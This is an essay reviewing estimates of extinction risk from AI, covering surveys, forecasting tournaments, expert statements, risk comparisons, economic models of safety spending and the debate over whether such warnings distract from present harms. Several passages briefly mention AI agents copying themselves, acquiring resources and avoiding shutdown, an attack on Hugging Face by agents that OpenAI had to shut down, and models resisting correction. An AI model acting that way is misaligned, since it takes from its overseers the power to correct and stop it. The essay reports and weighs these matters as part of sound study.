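Surveys at events about AI risk show how strongly self-selection can affect estimates. At a Harvard University event, people answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the discussion started. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Differences in wording and date may explain part of each gap, but people who already fear a danger are also the most likely to attend a meeting about it or make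 a career of preventing it.

### What the same researchers hope for

Someone can give disaster a 10% chance and still expect things to go well. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

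They also disagreed about policy. In December 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

By contrast, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The events of the summer may have changed people's minds, but the two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so comparing their results doesn't measure a change of opinion.

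Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is compatible with the 10% median, because a researcher can believe the risk is real and still worry more about something else. But the study shows that asking researchers about extinction gives a different picture of their priorities than letting them name their own concerns.

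### A tournament between experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by making people defend their estimates. Between June and October 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. They could change their figures at each stage. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, the institute rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say, and also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

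| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. This is much narrower than the outcome AI Impacts asked about, which helps explain why the experts' 3% is below the survey medians. The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and definitions can't explain that gap because both groups answered the same question.

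Months of discussion hardly changed this. One of several reasons the organisers considered was that participants hadn't engaged seriously with one another's arguments. To test this, the institute ran a smaller study in 2023 with 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and debating, but neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

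The groups could summarise each other's arguments, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator, such as METR, concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that finding out whether this would happen would close the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. The attack on Hugging Face came closer to such a finding than earlier incidents, but OpenAI was able to shut its agents down.

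Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people would adapt as AI improved, so a claim of extinction within decades needed very strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was reason to expect an upheaval, and wanted evidence that it would be safe. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Their dispute was therefore largely about how much time people will have, and many of the sceptics' reasons for calm depended on advanced AI arriving slowly.

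A good record on short-term forecasts doesn't show whose long-term estimate to trust. The institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so that July. The superforecasters were further off, and their low estimate for extinction probably came partly from the same expectation of slow progress. But across all the short-term questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had predicted the near future well were not clearly more or less worried about extinction.

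### The institute's newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. It can check the answers to many of its questions within months. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026.

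In the spring of 2026, the panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polls the best attempt so far to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg's answer was "probably not", though it considered the odds disturbingly high. But the panel's threshold is well short of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

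The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked this panel's experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after criticism, according to a reader in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share differs from the probability because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect some colleagues to call it rapid.

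### Statements by individuals

The figures that received the most attention in 2026 came from individuals. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, his colleague Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. When the BBC then asked Hinton about a 10% chance, he said it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

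Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, collected other estimates in interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared human survival to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were the most willing to talk.

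| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving | Human extinction | If people create superintelligence | About 50% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | No period | At least 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, over 270 experts | More than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

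The last row is a group estimate from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Four of the five rows contain the number 10%, but they describe very different outcomes. A severe cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the MIT definition. Hubinger's figure is much more alarming than the tournament's 3%, both because it is higher and because it covers ten years instead of 78. A constant 10% chance per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, although someone might expect most of the danger in the first few years after superhuman AI arrives.

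Even careful outlets can confuse these periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gave Hubinger's period as the next decade, but its summary at the top of the page gave it as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier.

In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the danger was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% after taking account of people who disagreed with him. This is a sensible way to reach a judgement, but it means that his estimate is not independent of theirs. Many people in the field have also read the same books and worked in the same few companies, so a dozen similar estimates may contain much less information than a dozen independent measurements would.

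### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no base rate or tested model for superhuman AI, so they would have to rely on their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record on elections or wars doesn't show skill at predicting an unprecedented event.

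Their point about track records is hard to answer, because even a long record is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The chance of that result was about 5% if the first forecaster was right and 74% if the second was. So it takes hundreds of questions to distinguish between two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. Here only one question matters, whether humans go extinct, and if they did, no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

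Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, goes further, saying in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Ten years without a catastrophe would not refute a 10% estimate, but one outcome cannot refute any forecast short of certainty. The steps in the argument are easier to test than its conclusion. Researchers can test whether models resist correction and whether they do so more often as they become more capable, and forecasters should revise their estimates based on the results.

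Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's feeling that the danger is about 10% isn't such a reason. The same objection applies to reassuring figures, such as LeCun's claim that the danger is below the chance of an asteroid wiping people out. He also has no past cases, tested model or track record on such questions.

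### Whether anyone can avoid an estimate

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a $1 million wall would fully protect a town from a flood that would cause $100 million in damage. If only money matters, a council that refuses to build the wall is acting as though the chance of that flood were below 1%. The town is just as unprotected if the councillors refuse because they think nobody can know the chance. Similarly, a government that lets companies train ever more capable AI systems has made a decision, even if it has never estimated the danger.

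The reply is right that abstaining isn't neutral, but a decision only sets a limit on how likely the people making it think the danger is. The councillors might have refused whether they put the chance at 0.9% or at one in a million, or they might just doubt that the wall would hold. Similarly, officials who reject a halt to AI development may think that the danger is serious but that a halt would fail because other countries would carry on.

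An official also doesn't need an exact figure for every choice. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, and better security at AI companies is a good candidate. One of Hanania's readers, on the opposite side of the debate, made a related point: a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because people should try to make either one far smaller. This reasoning works for measures that sacrifice little. But a long halt would delay large benefits, so the choice could depend on whether the chance is 2% or 17%, or whether it is the superforecasters' 0.38% or Irving's 50%, and the estimates are least reliable for this kind of choice.

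Another reader of Hanania's pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe because he expects strict regulation, a government can't use his figure as a reason not to regulate. Surveys seldom ask people what policies they are assuming. The MIT estimate is more useful in this respect because it is explicitly conditional on there being no further safeguards.

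### What agreement among experts is worth

AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting how society will use those systems or how a conflict between people and machines would end. Many have also given the subject little thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where P(doom) means the probability of catastrophe, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that people become concerned once they learn the arguments, or that people who are already concerned seek them out.

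The surveys do refute the claim that only a fringe takes the danger seriously. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in AI Impacts' newest round, half of those who replied gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. An official therefore can't dismiss one researcher's warning as eccentric, but would still have to examine the reasons for it, because researchers could share a mistaken fear just as they shared the mistaken expectation that AI would progress slowly.

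## How the risk compares with other threats, and what that would justify spending

An official deciding how much to spend on AI risk needs estimates for the other dangers that compete for the same money. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of various existential catastrophes in the next hundred years. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did the same for several kinds of disaster before 2100. Hadshar compares most of these figures in a post written with the institute.

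| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Superforecasters: at least 10% of people die | What the estimates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% | Judgement alone |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% | Mostly judgement |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% | Base rates for outbreaks, judgement for the worst cases |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% | Physical models of the damage, judgement about the chance of war |
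| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | Part of 0.0043% for all natural disasters | Part of 0.05% for all natural disasters | Base rates and physical models |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' because he includes disasters that people survive but never recover from, and he covers about 20 more years. Those differences hardly explain why his figure for AI is 26 times theirs and his figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times theirs. Still, both rank AI as the most likely of these causes of extinction. They agree only loosely on the ratios between dangers, despite Hadshar's claim that they agree. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider it about five times as likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, at nearly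 twice the figure for AI.

The evidence behind the figures differs greatly. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) describes Ord's argument about natural dangers, which starts from humans having survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. At 0.1% it would be 14%, and at Ord's figure of 0.01% it would be 82%. Only a species that survived can do this calculation, so the record is slightly weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but it still makes a high natural risk very hard to believe. Astronomers have also found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit Earth this century.

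Humanity's long record of survival can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that people have only just created. Physicists can at least model the damage from a nuclear war, but no comparable model exists for AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained that he hadn't rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would cause extinction.

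In the same update, nearly four years after the book, Ord thought that the risk from nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that the risk from climate change had fallen. His view of AI was mixed. The leading systems were now language models rather than game-playing agents. Language models aren't inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book didn't directly apply. But the race to build advanced AI now involved the world's largest companies. Companies have since turned language models into agents, as he thought they could, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring.

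All of these figures are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so each figure probably reflects, in part, a person's general outlook. Comparing one group's figures for several dangers partly avoids this problem.

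### A lower bar for a bigger bang

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday.

His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle program had two fatal losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

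Price wants a far stricter standard for AI. Assuming about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he calculates roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 800 expected deaths, about as many as airlines have in a very bad year. But airlines measure risk per flight, and Price doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. If it were each new model, the total risk would grow with every release.

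Price also argues that anyone who wants to set the AI danger aside should have to show that it is extremely unlikely, while investigating it requires much less evidence. Emergency rooms similarly admit many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Even the superforecasters, who were the tournament's sceptics about AI, gave an estimate of 0.38%, which is 38,000 times Price's upper bound.

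### Expected deaths in a decade

Multiplying a probability by 8 billion gives the expected deaths among people alive today.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | Asteroids and comets, from Ord's figure for a century | 800 |
| 0.01% | AI, from the superforecasters' 0.03% by 2050 | 800,000 |
| 1% | AI, a middle case | 80 million |
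| 10% | AI, slightly below Hubinger's estimate | 800 million |

Even on the lowest estimate, the expected deaths from AI are 1,000 times those from an asteroid that ends humanity, and on the highest they are a million times as many. Including smaller asteroids would raise the asteroid figure, but not enough to close the gap. So if tracking asteroids is worthwhile, even the superforecasters' figure is a strong reason to do some work on AI.

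The comparison is less one-sided with everyday dangers such as road crashes, which kill roughly 12 million people a decade. If the probability of extinction from AI is 0.01%, its expected toll is about a fifteenth of that, and a government could reasonably put road safety first, particularly since it knows how to make roads safer. At 1%, the expected toll from AI is nearly seven times that of road crashes. The two are equal at 0.15%, and serious forecasters have given estimates both above and below that figure.

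### From a danger to a measure

Expected deaths measure how much there is to lose, but the value of a precaution depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent. A research programme that cut a 0.01% risk by a tenth would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. A treaty that nobody obeyed would prevent none, even if the risk were 10%. Price's principle therefore supports studying a danger, and it may support cheap precautions, but it can't show that halting AI development is better than stronger security or more research.

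Comparing the risks may not show which field should get the money. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that in many AI extinction scenarios, people are killed by a virus or nuclear weapons. He finds it odd that these scenarios cause alarm about AI but not about underinvestment in public health or disarmament. His point is strong where AI merely helps a person make a virus, because better defences would work against that virus whoever designed it. It is weaker for loss of control, because a capable system blocked from one weapon could look for another. Benthall would study that danger too, for example by examining how people could cut off an AI system's energy and parts.

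A second problem is that any catastrophe somebody can describe may clear a low bar. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You doubt him, so he promises a bigger one. If you decide only by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value, and your doubts don't grow as fast as his promises, he can always name a reward large enough to make you pay.

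One defence is to ask for evidence before doing the multiplication. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The fear was worth studying, and physicists found that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth or other planets. There is no comparable natural evidence about superhuman AI, but the warnings have more support than the mugger's promise, from laboratory tests and the attack on Hugging Face.

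People are also bad at judging tiny probabilities. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. Even so, a calculation that depends on the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% is very unreliable. Estimates of 1% or 10% are also uncertain, but people who hold them aren't reasoning from a tiny probability.

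### Growth against extinction

Slowing AI could also delay its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models this trade-off. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and he asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, it should keep using AI as long as:

*yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth*

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. A typical American figure for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If it also brings a 1% risk of extinction each year, the risk multiplied by six is 6%, which is less than the growth, and society should go on. If the risk is 2%, the result is 12%, which is more than the growth,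 and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but they show how a small difference can reverse the decision.

In the 1% case, society should eventually stop too, because as people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them than further growth. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If it loses value slowly (economists call this logarithmic utility), people should carry on for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

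Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. Under the cautious assumption, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% yearly growth, and only up to 7.1% for unlimited wealth, because extra money adds less to well-being as people get richer. But if AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Longer lives offset the risk of death directly, and each additional year doesn't lose value as additional money does. A 10% risk would therefore be too high for wealth alone but acceptable if AI also brought another century of life.

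That result is the best argument against assuming that precaution does no harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI halved that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million people dying who could have lived longer, about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.4% chance of extinction. A one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points to save lives on balance among people alive today.

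This version of the model is weak because it compares using AI now with never using it. If researchers could make AI safer first, people might get most of the extra years at much less risk. Jones acknowledges this, and Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for a pause to work on safety. Houlden also shows that the case for accepting a high risk weakens in Jones's simple model once the economy can grow without advanced AI. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider the risk of extinction worse. No laboratory has shown that AI can double the human lifespan.

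### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks what making it safer is worth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

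That is what removing the whole risk would be worth, and money might remove only some of it. The main equation allows for this:

*safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Jones starts with a 1% risk and a low guess of 0.01 for effectiveness. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so even this rough calculation justifies spending nearly 2% of GDP.

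His full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. It also assumes that money can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs and no value placed on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American per year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

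| Change to the starting case | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

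The best amount to spend on safety can fall when spending is more effective, because less money is then needed to remove most of the removable risk. It also falls to zero when spending is very ineffective, as it would be if a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose. He drew the risk evenly from the range 0% to 2%, so only one simulation in 200 used a risk as low as the superforecasters' 0.01% a decade.

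Other people's estimates of the risk lead to very different budgets. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, or about 0.4% a decade. With 0.4% in Jones's equation and his other inputs unchanged, the justified spending is about 6% of GDP. It rises to nearly 40% for a 10% risk and falls to zero for the superforecasters' 0.01%. Because the risk is an input, the model can't settle the dispute between worried experts and sceptics.

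The least certain input to Jones's calculation is how much spending would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has measured this, and spending has never come close to these levels. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, which a small research field could not use well at short notice. The COVID-19 comparison obscures this difficulty, because most of the 4% was output lost when people stayed at home, not money that researchers had to spend. It is a better guide to what a slowdown might be worth than to the right size for a research budget. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number, and his calculation supports raising spending more convincingly than it supports any particular amount.

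### Whether the case needs future generations

Some writers base the case for preventing extinction on the people who could live in the future. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that Earth could support at least 10 million billion future lives if it stays habitable for another billion years. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

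David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself, has also criticized such calculations. He argues that surviving one danger doesn't guarantee humanity another billion years. A billion years contains 10 million centuries, and even if the risk of extinction were only one in a million per century, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.005%. He objects, too, to assuming huge future populations when birth rates in many countries are too low to maintain their current populations.

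In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that believing in high risk can make safety work less valuable. If the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and the same in every later century, humanity will survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. If the risk were one in 1,000 per century, removing this century's share would raise the average from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, which is valuable but far less than a billion years. Ord answers that the present danger is temporary and that people who get through it will be much safer. Bostrom's enormous figure depends on something like this being true, and there is little evidence for it.

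These objections barely weaken the case for spending if the risk is around 1%, because Jones reaches 15.8% without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that a democracy can't adopt the argument from future generations as policy, because it would require governments to reduce the risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people alive now.

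If the risk is 0.01%, as the superforecasters estimate, Jones's model justifies spending only if future people count for more than 20 times as much as everyone alive today. Thorstad's objections therefore apply most strongly to people who think the danger is very unlikely but still want a large response.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if AI brings unlimited wealth but no extra years of life, doing so lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later gets the longer life too. Few people would accept a 91% risk on those terms, which is a good reason not to let such a model determine the decision.

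### On a par in severity, probability, expected loss or priority

An AI system that killed everyone would be as severe as the worst asteroid impact and worse than any nuclear war known to be possible with present arsenals. This is true by definition and doesn't show that such an event is likely.

AI is a much more probable threat than asteroids on every estimate in the first table. Even the superforecasters consider it roughly as likely as nuclear war or pandemics to cause mass death. They put the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13% for AI, 4% for nuclear war and 1.8% for natural and engineered pandemics combined.

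The superforecasters' figures also allow a rough comparison of expected loss, assuming that each disaster short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity, the minimum to count as a disaster.

| Danger | Expected deaths by 2100, superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|
| AI | 44 million |
| Nuclear war | 37 million |
| Natural and engineered pandemics | 15 million |
| Asteroids and other natural disasters | 0.7 million |

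On these figures, AI and nuclear war are about equal. Using the AI experts' answers would raise the AI figure to about 310 million. Small differences between rows aren't meaningful, because the table uses medians, while a proper expected loss would use means and actual death tolls. But the first two rows are nearly equal even though they use answers from the group that was less worried about AI, and this is the best support in these numbers for the comparison with nuclear war.

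Priority depends on what more money would achieve. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the dangers, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded compared with other dangers but didn't think it deserved the most money overall. That supports grouping AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and giving it a larger share of new money.

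## Whether the warnings distract from other harms or serve the companies

Some critics object to the warnings about AI regardless of how large the risk is. They think that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, helps AI companies win investors or favourable rules, or could push governments into drastic measures with dangers of their own.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about rules. Price quotes the editorial's conclusion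 that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors wanted serious discussion of actual risks, by which critics of this kind usually mean biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes and loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues turn such complaints into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises.

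Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but people who defend the warnings think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, as they do in many industries, but tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play dangers down. Companies and governments also still act on present harms. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

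These examples show that politicians and companies can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. California's legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and they could have spent it on something else. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether such campaigns distract people.

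Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that worry about one danger from AI can lead people to examine others. They concede that priorities sometimes conflict. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data could be a good use of money for reducing present harms but a poor one for preventing loss of control.

### Testing it on the public

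If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, those who have just read such warnings should care less about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

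The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The texts were real news items, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

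The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

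An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers stop caring about bias or job losses.

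The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could raise both ratings at once, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose. A few headlines may also have less effect than years of conferences and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

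The evidence on institutions is thin and fairly old. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that as concern about extinction rose, Google searches for AI ethics grew or held steady and ethics organisations kept receiving funding. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers. The committee didn't rule out catastrophe, however. A better test would compare the grants and parliamentary hours devoted to present harms before and after a burst of extinction news, such as the one in September 2026.

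Distraction may be more common among specialists. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in a keynote speech that AI researchers were worrying about the wrong things. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, an audience member complained that the nearer dangers she raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already known. She replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

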